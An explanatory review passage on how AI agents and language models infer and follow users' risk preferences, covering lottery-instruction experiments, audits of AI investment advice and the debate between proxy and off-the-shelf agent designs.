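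The results varied at least as much as in negotiations between people. Participants' measured characteristics explained about 17% of the variation. The agents had no access to these characteristics, so the characteristics must have affected the results through the instructions. Embeddings (numerical representations of text), presumably of the instructions, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own objective "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of economic inequality.

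Some of the variation may reflect participants' risk preferences rather than their skill. An agent that holds out for a better price risks ending with no deal, so a cautious participant could reasonably tell her agent to settle early. Imas and colleagues argue, however, that the common goal prevents differences in risk aversion from affecting the results.

Users of ordinary chatbots can also correct a misunderstanding, which participants in the lottery experiment could not do. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that highly fluent users refine a model's output until they get what they need, while less fluent users tend to accept what it gives them. This is partly true by definition, since fluency is judged by the same kinds of behaviour. If the pattern holds for decisions about risk, the 71% match rate understates what some users could achieve in conversation, but it may be about right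 for those who accept the first answer.

### Who loses most by writing

The three-point advantage is an average, and results varied widely between participants. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of them, instructions gave better predictions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Since each person made only 13 new choices, many of these differences amount to one or two questions and could be due to chance.

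A more reliable pattern is that instructions fell further behind past choices in match rate as people violated expected utility theory more often. The first 13 questions gave each participant four chances to violate the theory, two through the common ratio effect or its reverse and two through a related inconsistency called the common consequence effect. For people with no violations, the gap in match rate was about one point and not statistically significant. Each violation lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for past choices, so the gap was about seven points for people with all four.

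Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences. Someone who fits expected utility theory only has to describe how much she values different amounts of money, while someone who doesn't may also have to explain how she treats probabilities. But carelessness would produce a similar pattern. A participant who answered at random would show two of the four violations on average, and her choices would be hard to predict from any information. A participant who was careless with the lotteries probably also put little effort into her instructions.

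### Choosing which agent to trust

Before the new choices, participants chose whether a third agent should work from their instructions or from their earlier choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 195 people in this comparison, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%, so some participants may have had a little insight into which agent would do better. Even perfect insight would not have led everyone to pick the more accurate agent, because which agent did better over 13 questions depended partly on chance.

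Participants mostly acted on their beliefs about which agent was more accurate. When asked later how many questions each agent had predicted correctly, 82% gave the agent they had chosen a score at least as high as the other's. But these beliefs were inaccurate on average: people who relied on their instructions thought the instructions worked better, although their past choices did, and people who relied on their past choices correctly thought those worked better but greatly overestimated the difference. A company that lets users decide how to convey their preferences can't assume they will choose the more accurate method.

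### When instructions and past choices conflict

The two Claude agents made opposite predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. Ellis and Huang used these cases to see what an agent does when it has both kinds of information. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4, which was tested on its own set of conflicts.

Ellis and Huang connect the difference to training. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written set of principles, which they say gives priority to the goals a user states, while OpenAI uses human ratings of answers, which they say doesn't prioritize those goals in the same way. This explanation is conjecture, because the experiment compared two finished models that differ in many other respects and did not vary how either was trained. Testing several models from each company would at least show whether the difference is specific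 to these two.

The match rates give a rough idea of which source was right. Each question has two options, so when the predictions conflict, exactly one of them is correct. Let s be the share of conflicts in which the past choices gave the correct prediction. The overall advantage of past choices was 3.4 points, and conflicts made up 25% of the questions, so

0.25 × [s − (1 − s)] = 0.034

s ≈ 0.57

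When past choices and instructions conflicted, the choices were therefore right about 57% of the time and the instructions about 43%, yet Claude followed the instructions twice as often. It could still have been accurate if it recognised when the instructions were more reliable.

This calculation treats the person's new choices as what she really wants. That is reasonable when the aim is prediction, but a participant might write "always take the higher average payment" because she knows that she sometimes gets nervous, chooses otherwise, and regrets it. An agent that followed her instruction would lose points each time this happened again, and the match rate can't distinguish it from an agent that misunderstood her.

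### Learning risk aversion from simulated choices

Earlier work on learning from choices used simulated people, whose preferences the researchers knew exactly. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) first tested an older GPT model and found that it could adapt its recommendations to a simulated customer's risk aversion. They have since repeated the work with GPT-5, Gemini and Claude.

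In each round, a simulated customer divides a budget of 100 between two assets. A fair coin decides which asset pays out, at 1 per unit. The customer can hedge by buying some of both, or buy more of the cheaper one for a higher average return. The language model sees up to 125 of these decisions and recommends what the customer should buy at 25 new sets of prices.

The customer's preferences have two parts. One is a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, which Kim and colleagues call ρ (the r of the earlier examples). The other is disappointment aversion, β, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome:

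U = [1 / (2 + β)] × u(better payoff) + [(1 + β) / (2 + β)] × u(worse payoff)

With β = 0, both outcomes count equally and the formula gives expected utility. With β = 0.5, the weights are 40% and 60%.

For a fairly typical customer (ρ = 0.45, β = 0.1), GPT-5's recommendations after five example choices were within 5% of the best allocation on average, and 125 choices did not improve them. But Wang and colleagues found that 40 example choices didn't help the small open models they tested, so models seem to differ in their ability to learn a risk attitude from examples.

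GPT-5 did not learn disappointment aversion for most customers. Even after 125 choices, its recommendations to the typical customer implied a β close to zero. This mistake barely harms her. If the assets cost 2 and 5, she should buy about 36 units of the cheaper one and 6 of the more expensive one, while a customer with β = 0 should buy about 38 and 5. But a customer with β = 0.9 should buy about 21 and 12, so an adviser that ignored her disappointment aversion would recommend far too much risk.

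Disappointment aversion also helps explain why some people are hard to describe, because it allows the common ratio effect. In the general version of the theory, a chance p of winning counts as p / [1 + (1 − p)β]. Suppose β = 0.5 and the person otherwise values every dollar equally. The 80% chance of $40 is then worth $29.09, so she takes the sure $30. The 25% chance of $30 is worth $5.45 and the 20% chance of $40 is worth $5.71, so she takes the 20% chance of $40. An agent that assumes expected utility can't predict both choices, whatever level of risk aversion it assigns to her.

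Both parts of the preference can be learned from the data, since Claude and three standard machine-learning methods learned them across most of the range that Kim and colleagues tested. With only one example, GPT-5 also failed a more basic test by putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset for some customers with low risk aversion. This recommendation was dominated, because both assets were equally likely to pay and the same money in the cheaper one would have given the same chance of a larger payoff. GPT-5 apparently copied the example's pattern without checking whether it made sense at the new prices.

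The simulated customers always chose exactly what their preferences implied, which real people don't do. This makes the task easier than the one in the lottery experiment, so the success with five examples here may not carry over to five decisions by a real investor.

### Turning a written preference into numbers

Some systems use a language model to convert a user's description of their preferences into numbers, such as how much they would pay for each option, and then choose the option with the best score. This works only if the numbers are consistent with one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this consistency using flights, apartments and hotels rather than gambles. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, including "Keeping the fare low is my main priority," so the test concerns how models interpret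 written preferences, not how well people write them.

The researchers asked the model for the same information in two ways. In one prompt, they asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. In the other, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $400 for a fast flight and $300 for a slow one, and the tickets cost $350 and $200. The fast flight is then worth $50 more to her than its price, and the slow one $100 more. To be consistent, the model should answer the second prompt by estimating that the slow ticket could cost $50 more before she was indifferent. If it answers instead that the slow ticket would have to become cheaper, that answer favors the fast flight, while its earlier estimates favor the slow one.

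Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked every question 15 times to separate real disagreement from random variation. They looked for the set of item values that best reproduced all of a model's average answers. No set reproduced them exactly for any model. The remaining error was typically 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions were unusual, with prices from $100 to $1,000 a night and ratings from half a star to five stars, so the larger error may not be typical of ordinary bookings.

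The two kinds of prompt gave significantly different values in 42% to 88% of the direct comparisons, depending on the model. They clearly favoured opposite options much less often, in 2% of comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The inconsistency therefore matters most when a system uses the size of the values, for example to decide how much to bid, and less when it only has to pick the better of two options.

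Perfect consistency may be too strict a standard. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which is false for someone whose rent takes most of her income. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But a user who writes one description reasonably expects the model to apply one set of preferences, and a system that asks the model only one kind of question will never reveal that its answers to different kinds conflict.

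The agents in the lottery experiment avoided this problem because they predicted choices directly. A system that instead converted "I am cautious" into a certainty equivalent for each investment would depend on the model's numbers. Models given no stated preference often priced gambles inconsistently with their choices, and Ford and colleagues found a similar conflict when the preference was stated but the outcomes were certain. Nobody seems to have tested the case an investment adviser would face, where a user describes her attitude to risk and the model has to price gambles for her.

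## Audits of investment advice

A client who tells an adviser how much risk she will accept and then asks where to put her savings is much like a user who states a preference and asks a model about two gambles. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using AI tools for financial guidance. Researchers audit such advice by describing a client to a model, changing some of the facts and comparing the recommended portfolios. In most of these audits, the preference is the client's and the model acts as her adviser.

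Investments differ from the gambles in most experiments because nobody knows the probabilities and because the client can divide her money. A small change in her risk attitude should therefore shift the recommendation slightly instead of flipping it. The economist Robert Merton worked out the size of the shift in 1969. For a client with constant relative risk aversion r, the share of her wealth to hold in stocks is

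share = (expected return on stocks − safe return) / (r × variance of stock returns)

Choukhmane and colleagues assume that stocks return 6.4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. The share to hold in stocks is then 0.064 / (r × 0.04), or 1.6 / r. A client with r = 5 should hold 32% in stocks, and one with r = 10 should hold 16%. Holt and Laury's typical participants, with r between 0.3 and 0.5, should hold only stocks. Their choices involved a few dollars and the estimates exclude their other wealth, so an r measured that way is a poor guide to choosing a portfolio.

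Wealth in this formula includes future earnings. Suppose two clients both have r = 5 and $100,000 in savings. One is retired with no other income and should hold $32,000 in stocks. The other has a secure job that will pay her the equivalent of another $200,000. Her total wealth is $300,000, so she should hold $96,000 in stocks, which is 96% of her savings. Both clients could truthfully give the same answer to a question about risk, but they need different portfolios.

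### Willingness and capacity

Financial regulators require an adviser's recommendation to be suitable for the particular client. In the European Union, this requirement is part of MiFID II, the law on investment services, and the European Securities and Markets Authority publishes guidelines on it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the standard of conduct for brokers. The SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, have both issued guidance or reports on automated advice. According to *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the European guidelines require advisers to collect reliable information and check that it is consistent, while the American guidance stresses the design of the client questionnaire.

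Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, describe suitability as an assessment of a client's willingness to take risk and her capacity for it. Willingness covers her risk tolerance and investment objectives. Capacity covers her financial resources, how long she can leave the money invested and how soon she may need cash. An adviser can largely work out her capacity from her circumstances, but only she can report her willingness.

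A client's stated attitude to risk can conflict with how much she can afford to lose. Suppose she has $50,000 in savings and must pay $40,000 of it towards a house next year, so she can afford to lose $10,000. If stocks might fall by 40% in that time, she can safely hold at most $25,000 in stocks, or half her savings, even if she describes herself as an aggressive investor.

### How far stated tolerance decides the portfolio

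Ross and Lo tested whether models take account of both. They generated 1,000 client profiles by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each attribute while keeping the attributes almost uncorrelated. The clients were aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and savings from $0 to $8.2 million. The profiles also covered debt, dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, a timeline from "1-5" to "30+" years, and risk tolerance (conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive or aggressive).

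OpenAI's GPT-4o and three sizes of its newer GPT-5.4 then acted as advisers. Each model divided every client's money among up to 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, stock funds and cryptocurrency, and explained its choices.

To find out which attributes mattered, Ross and Lo trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommended allocations from the profiles. For each type of asset, they used either a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better. They then calculated each attribute's share of the total influence on the prediction. The table gives the share for stated risk tolerance.

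| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | below 29.8% |

Age and timeline had much less influence than tolerance in most models, and income had very little. GPT-5.4 spread its attention more widely, and the client's liquid assets mattered most for how much cash it recommended. (The paper's text puts the share for risk tolerance at 57% to 88%, but its own tables show lower figures for two of the four models, even for stocks.)

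Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. They measure it by squaring each attribute's share and adding the squares, so a score of 1 means that a single attribute determines the decision. GPT-4o scored 0.780 for stocks, nearly all of which comes from risk tolerance (0.882² = 0.778). The simple model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock allocations, so the score is not just due to a bad fit.

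A high score isn't always a fault. GPT-4o scored 0.704 for tax-advantaged accounts because its recommendation depended mostly on whether the client was saving for someone's education. The products in that group include a college savings plan, which is of little use to a client without that goal.

The researchers also had the models search the web before answering. This cut the influence of risk tolerance on GPT-4o's cash allocation from 82.4% to 42.1%, but raised its influence on GPT-5.4 Mini's stock allocation from 53.5% to 62.5%. Searching also made different clients' portfolios more alike for all three GPT-5.4 models. When search was optional, the models almost never used it, so ordinary users may see little of either effect.

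### Whether the reliance is a mistake

Advisers are supposed to follow a client's risk tolerance, so a model that does the same may be behaving correctly. Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance in an earlier study of 32 models and, according to Ross and Lo, considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo reply that the rules also require advisers to assess risk capacity, and that clients' answers about their own tolerance are unreliable.

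The reply about capacity is right about what suitability requires, but the audit does not show that the models fail to meet that requirement. For example, an adviser might work out one limit on stocks from a client's willingness and another from her capacity, then recommend the lower one. Half of the clients might be able to afford any loss, while the other half, like the client who is buying a house, can afford to hold at most 50% in stocks.

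| Share of stocks the client is willing to hold | Recommendation if she can afford any loss | Recommendation if she can afford at most 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

This adviser never recommends more risk than a client's capacity allows. Yet if all eight cases are equally common, tolerance alone accounts for 82% of the variance in its recommendations, close to the figure for GPT-4o. Capacity changes the recommendation only for risk-tolerant clients who can't afford losses, and an average over all clients mostly hides its effect on them.

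A more direct test would compare aggressive clients who need their money soon with aggressive clients who don't. Ross and Lo report influence only across the whole sample. Their profiles could also make the comparison harder, because the attributes are drawn almost independently and can produce a 75-year-old who plans to invest for more than 30 years. A model might sensibly give less weight to a timeline that looks like a mistake.

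The models seem to use age to limit how much risk they recommend. When Bakshi and colleagues described clients with the highest possible risk tolerance to seven newer models, the models recommended an average of 85% stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. But age is only one part of a client's capacity to take risk, and the prompts didn't mention when the clients would need their money.

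### Willingness inferred from wealth

If nobody states a risk tolerance, a model may infer one from facts that have more to do with the capacity to take risks. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models from 2024 a questionnaire that the brokerage Charles Schwab uses for its clients. Two questions are about the investor's time horizon and five are about risk tolerance. Each model answered as an investor instead of advising one, so the preference was assigned to the model. Each model answered the full questionnaire 100 times per persona. The table gives average scores for risk tolerance, with higher scores meaning more willingness to take risks.

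| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |

By default, GPT-4o took the most risk and gave the least consistent answers, while Gemini gave almost identical answers every time. All three models shifted in the expected direction when the prompt specified a risk attitude.

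Gemini and Llama gave a person with below-average wealth an even lower risk-tolerance score than a person described as risk-averse. This is partly reasonable, because the questionnaire counts investment knowledge and past investments towards risk tolerance, and poorer people tend to have less of both. But a client with little money may be willing to take risks that she can't afford. An adviser who treats her low capacity for risk as unwillingness to take it may recommend a suitable portfolio without noticing that she would have chosen a riskier one.

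The risk-neutral persona scored roughly halfway between the other two risk attitudes. An investor who is risk-neutral in the economic sense should instead score much like a risk-seeker. The models apparently took "risk-neutral" to mean moderate, as many users would. A user who means the term in its technical sense could get a portfolio far more cautious than she asked for.

The personas also affected the models' investment horizons. GPT-4o's score on the time-horizon questions rose from 12.31 for the risk-averse persona to 17.78 for the risk-seeking one, while Gemini's fell from 18 to 10. An investor's attitude to risk doesn't determine when she will need her money. Cho and colleagues didn't ask the models for portfolios, so we can't tell whether these differences would have changed the advice.

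### The same client asked twice

Ross and Lo's other reply to the defence was that stated risk tolerance is unreliable. To measure how much this matters, Bakshi and colleagues used the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviewed households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times it asked which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take, from "substantial financial risks" to none. The researchers kept the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times. In results weighted to represent the population, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

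Some of these people had probably changed their minds, since the financial crisis happened between the interviews. But the average answer hardly changed, and people also gave different answers in calmer times. In a Swiss and German study that asked for a rating from 0 to 10, 36% of 171 people changed their rating by at least two points within six months.

The researchers then built 800 client profiles from the American survey. One describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets, who is willing to take "average financial risks expecting to earn average returns". Each model received every profile twice, once with the client's 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, with all other facts kept at their 2007 values. The model had to give the percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in stocks.

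| Model | Average change, all households | Average change if the answer changed | Average change with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

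The changes are measured in percentage points of the recommended stock share. Rewording the prompt or telling the model that it must act in the client's best interest had little effect on these changes.

On average, changing the client's answer by one level moved the recommended share in stocks by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points, depending on the model. For a client with $37,000, that is about $7,200 to $10,500 moved into or out of stocks. Bakshi and colleagues also cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, in which a language model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. Human advisers often give similar portfolios to very different clients, so their weaker response doesn't make them better advisers.

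A strong response would be correct if the client's attitude had really changed. In Merton's formula, doubling r halves the share in stocks. Bakshi and colleagues found that each point on a 0-to-10 rating moved the advice by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40 but only 5.2 for those aged 60 and over, and the formula gives some support to this difference. If r rises from 5 to 10, the client with $200,000 in future earnings should go from 96% to 48% in stocks, while the retired client should go only from 32% to 16%. The stronger response to young clients may therefore be right, but it makes a mistaken answer more harmful to them. Young people also changed their answers more often. Their advice moved by an average of 20.4 points between the two interviews, compared with 10.0 points for the oldest group.

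GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash took the lowest rating literally, recommending no stocks to any of the 100 clients who rated their willingness at 0, whatever their age or wealth. Under Merton's formula, even a very cautious client should hold some stocks, because the share 1.6 / r never reaches zero. But a client who picks the lowest rating may be giving an instruction rather than describing a level of r, and an adviser can't tell which from the rating alone.

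### How much an unreliable answer should count

To judge whether the models respond too strongly, Bakshi and colleagues use a result from the theory of psychological testing. Suppose a client's answer is her true attitude plus random error. The adviser can improve on the answer by combining it with what her age, education, income and wealth predict. The weight to give the part of the answer that these facts don't predict is

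weight = (reliability − share predicted by the facts) / (1 − share predicted by the facts)

The correlation between the two answers, 0.47, serves as the reliability. The facts predict 21% of the variation in answers, so the weight on a client's answer is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's facts predict level 2 and she answers level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33.

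To apply this, the researchers needed to know how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, so they told the models that people almost always repeat their answers to this question. Five of the seven responded almost exactly as they had without this information, so they had apparently already been treating the answer as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 discounted the answer most, but its ordinary response was still 77% of its response to an answer described as reliable. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have.

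The exact figures are uncertain. If many people's attitudes really changed between 2007 and 2009, the answers were more reliable than the correlation suggests. Even at a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, six models would still respond 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly, though Claude Sonnet 5.5's response would be about right. The calculation also assumes the models took the statement about reliability at face value. The changes in advice don't depend on these assumptions.

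The researchers tried warning the models that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. In six models, the gap in advice between the two answers shrank by 4.0 to 8.7 points, but these models mostly relied more on the client's age and moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. The average share in stocks they recommended to clients unwilling to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

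This might well count as an improvement by Ross and Lo's measure, because the advice depends less on one attribute, but it is worse advice for a client who meant what she said. A model can therefore base its advice on more facts and still serve the client badly, especially if it uses her age to override her stated willingness to take risk instead of to estimate how much she can afford to lose.

### One clarifying question

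Bakshi and colleagues used 200 of the households to test the effect of asking a client about a changed answer, as a human adviser would. The prompts showed the model the client's previous and current answers, which differed by one level. In some conversations, the adviser asked which statement best described the client now, and whether any difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The client then replied either that she had misunderstood and her old answer still held, or that she had reconsidered and meant the new one.

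| What the model received | Unwanted change when the old answer still held | Change when the client meant the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Both answers and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Both answers and the client's explanation | 1.9 | 36.8 |

These are averages over the seven models, in percentage points. The warning halved the response to both mistakes and real changes, because the models could not distinguish them. The client's explanation removed nearly all of the response to mistakes and slightly strengthened the response to real changes. The benefit came from the information rather than the conversation, since the explanation worked almost as well when the researchers put the question and reply into a single prompt.

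This test was easy because the scripted reply identified the correct statement, so the model only had to replace one label with another. The researchers also supplied the question, which a model might not ask on its own. Real clients often struggle to put their preferences into words, and some would confirm a new answer but take it back a month later. First-time clients have no previous answer to compare with a new one.

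The explanation also did not address the client's capacity to bear losses. Once she had confirmed her answer, the models followed it at least as closely as before. To meet both parts of the suitability standard, an adviser would also need to ask when she will need the money and how much of it she could afford to lose.

### Advice on prompts that people wrote

Choukhmane and colleagues had 952 American adults write their own requests for financial advice, whereas all of the audits above give the model a tidy list of facts. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 89. For each simulated person in each year, they took the prompt of a survey participant of similar age, income and employment and updated its figures to match the simulated person's situation. GPT-5.2 gave advice in up to 200 words, a second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed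 it exactly.

The advice broadly agreed with standard economic theory. The recommended share of savings in stocks averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45. The researchers estimated that an investor who chose such portfolios would have an r of 5.3.

About 40% of the investment prompts in the study mentioned risk preferences, and the recommended stock share was about 2 points lower for those prompts than for the others. But the analysis records only whether a prompt mentioned risk preferences, so it groups cautious and bold statements together. The small average difference could hide large movements in opposite directions. People who mention risk may also differ in other ways, and the study never reverses a participant's stated risk preference.

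The researchers did randomise stated gender, by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the start of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified stocks by 0.54 percentage points in a single year. They suggest that the model may be using gender as a sign of risk preference, although it may also be repeating a stereotype. Stated risk tolerance had a much larger effect in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, where a change of one level moved the advice by about 20 points or more.

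When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. This is more variation than Bakshi and colleagues found when they repeated their prompts, perhaps because GPT-5.2 wrote ordinary text that a second model had to interpret, rather than a single number.

GPT-5.2 also tended to advise people on how to invest new savings without telling them to adjust what they already owned. Suppose a client's risk tolerance implies holding half her savings in stocks. If stocks rise by 40% and she does nothing, they will make up 58% of her savings, so she will be taking more risk even though her risk tolerance hasn't changed.

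### What happens to real clients

None of these audits tracked real people's finances. Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations and explicitly make no claim about harm. Choukhmane and colleagues calculate lifetime results, but only for simulated people who follow the advice every year. In one comparison, prompts written by women led to about $60,000 less wealth at age 60, on average, than prompts written by men. Even if the advice left real women with less wealth than men, whether it was bad for them would depend on how much risk they wanted to take.

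The simulated investors also can't panic, as real clients can. A client who calls herself aggressive may follow advice to hold 90% in stocks, then sell everything when her savings fall by a third. Although the advice matched her stated tolerance, she might have ended up richer with a portfolio she could bear to keep. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from customers of an AI-powered investment adviser, who did act on its recommendations. Those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took, but they may have been different kinds of investors to begin with. To learn whether following a stated tolerance serves people well, researchers would have to record clients' answers in advance, vary the advice at random and follow the clients through a market downturn.

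## Arguments over how far an assistant should follow a user's risk attitude

A study that tracked real clients could show what happens when an assistant follows their stated risk tolerance, but whether it should do so depends partly on whose judgment should count. Clatterbuck and colleagues address this question for AI agents, which act for a user with little supervision, and compare two ways to design them.

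A proxy agent copies the user's attitude to risk, as a good personal assistant would. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer fixes or tightly limits the risk attitude. The user chooses at most from a small menu, much as an employee picks a conservative, moderate or aggressive pension portfolio after experts have removed the options they consider unreasonable. Developers can also compromise, for example by building an agent that starts risk-neutral and moves only partway towards the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the off-the-shelf tool.

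### What each design assumes

The case for a proxy, an assistant that adopts the user's risk attitude, rests on the user's agency and trust. If an agent arranges meetings or sends emails in her name, other people will treat its decisions as hers, so it misrepresents her when it takes risks she would refuse. She may also distrust an agent that gambles more than she would, or lose patience with one that is too cautious for her.

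The case for an off-the-shelf tool rests partly on the idea that a risk attitude is only a strategy. On this view, the user is cautious only as a way to get what she wants, such as money or a good dinner, so a developer who knows a better way may use that instead. Clatterbuck and colleagues test the idea with the example of a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, wins, and leaves her slightly richer. The client seems to have lost nothing if she cares only about money, but she has lost something if she minds the risk itself.

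The lucky result makes the strategy view look better than it is. When the adviser placed the bet, the client could have lost everything, and by her standards it was a bad bet whatever the outcome. Under expected utility theory, the square-root user's caution reflects how much she values each extra dollar, so an agent that ignored it would be pursuing a different goal from hers, not just using a different strategy. The strategy view makes more sense on theories such as Buchak's, which separate risk attitude from the value of outcomes.

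A developer has a better reason not to copy a user's choices one by one when the agent will make many choices. Many people would refuse a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept 100 such tosses. Each toss is worth $125 on average (the paper gives $250), so 100 are worth $12,500, and the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. A proxy that copied the refusal every time would turn down a series that such a user would accept. But the agent could ask her about the whole series, whether it is a proxy or a tool.

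### When only the user can lose, and when others can

The other arguments for the off-the-shelf tool concern harm to others, recklessness and liability, and their strength depends on who bears the loss. Suppose an agent manages $5,000 of a user's spare savings and could invest it all in a venture with a 50% chance of returning $9,000 and a 50% chance of returning nothing. The expected value is $4,500, so a risk-neutral agent would refuse. But if the user likes risk and her coefficient r is −0.5, the venture is worth about $5,670 to her, and a proxy would invest.

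It is hard to justify stopping the user if the money is hers alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a developer reckless if it knows about a risk and takes inadequate precautions, and negligent if it doesn't know about the risk but should. They ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an agent that might put everything a client owns into lottery tickets. The user here, however, can lose only money she can spare, and she gives up $500 on average for a chance she values more. Refusing her would be paternalism, which Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge is controversial.

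Now suppose that half the $5,000 belongs to her partner, who has an r of 0.5 and knows nothing about the venture. His half of the venture, a 50% chance of $4,500, is worth only $1,125 to him, $1,375 less than the $2,500 he already has. Her half is worth about $2,835 to her, a gain of $335. A proxy that copied her attitude would therefore harm him, and her gain would be too small to compensate him.

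An off-the-shelf tool that allowed users to be no more risk-seeking than risk neutral would refuse this venture, but it would not reliably protect the partner. If the possible return rose to $11,000, the tool would invest, although his half would still be worth only $1,375 to him. He needs an agent that checks whose money it is and whether he has agreed. Clatterbuck and colleagues give a similar example of a driverless car whose passenger hates being late. The car might calculate that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Her preference is cautious, so limiting how much risk users may choose would not make the car safe for other people.

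Agents can't address every harm to others by getting consent, however. If many agents took much greater risks than most people do, speculation could drive up prices, and cautious people might have to accept risks they dislike to take part in the market. No agent can ask all of them for permission, so a limit on risk-taking that applies to every agent makes more sense.

Developers have a reason to limit their products when they could be held liable, but that doesn't always mean users should welcome the limits. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had promised against company policy. But after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the test driver, although Uber had disabled an automatic braking system. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers could similarly shift blame to users by making them approve an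 agent's plans at the last second. Such approval means little unless the user has the time and information to judge the plans. Their work received funding from OpenAI, a developer with an obvious interest in the outcome of these arguments.

Buchak argues that anyone deciding for a user whose risk attitude is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver needs his passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because he was fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that depriving someone of a gain can be as harmful as exposing her to a loss. They cite hypothetical figures from Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, in which $10,000 grew to $892,028 in an aggressive portfolio and $389,519 in a conservative one. The aggressive portfolio also lost 44.4% at its worst, compared with 14.0% for the conservative one, so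 some investors would have had good reason to avoid it. A chatbot can often avoid having to assume an attitude by asking the user which option she prefers.

### Which evidence shows a person's risk attitude

Both designs depend on knowing the user's attitude, either to copy it or to match her to an option on the menu. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that general self-reports and track records are better evidence of that attitude than choices between lotteries. They rely heavily on a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, which found that a simple question about willingness to take risks estimated people's general attitude fairly reliably. Smoking, traffic offences and job choices were also informative.

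People's choices between lotteries depend heavily on how researchers ask. People seem more cautious when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and even the ranking of participants from most to least cautious changes with the method. People choosing with imaginary money also underestimate how cautious they would be with real money. A model that fits such choices closely may therefore overfit, learning effects of the method as well as people's attitudes to risk.

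This is why Clatterbuck and colleagues think their broad classes, based on a rating from 0 to 10, may work better than fine calibration. With five classes, a travel agent might plan for arrival at the airport six hours before an international flight for users who answer 0 or 1, three hours before for those who answer 4 to 6, and one hour before for those who answer 9 or 10. The agent could then adjust to each user's feedback, but only for the same kind of decision.

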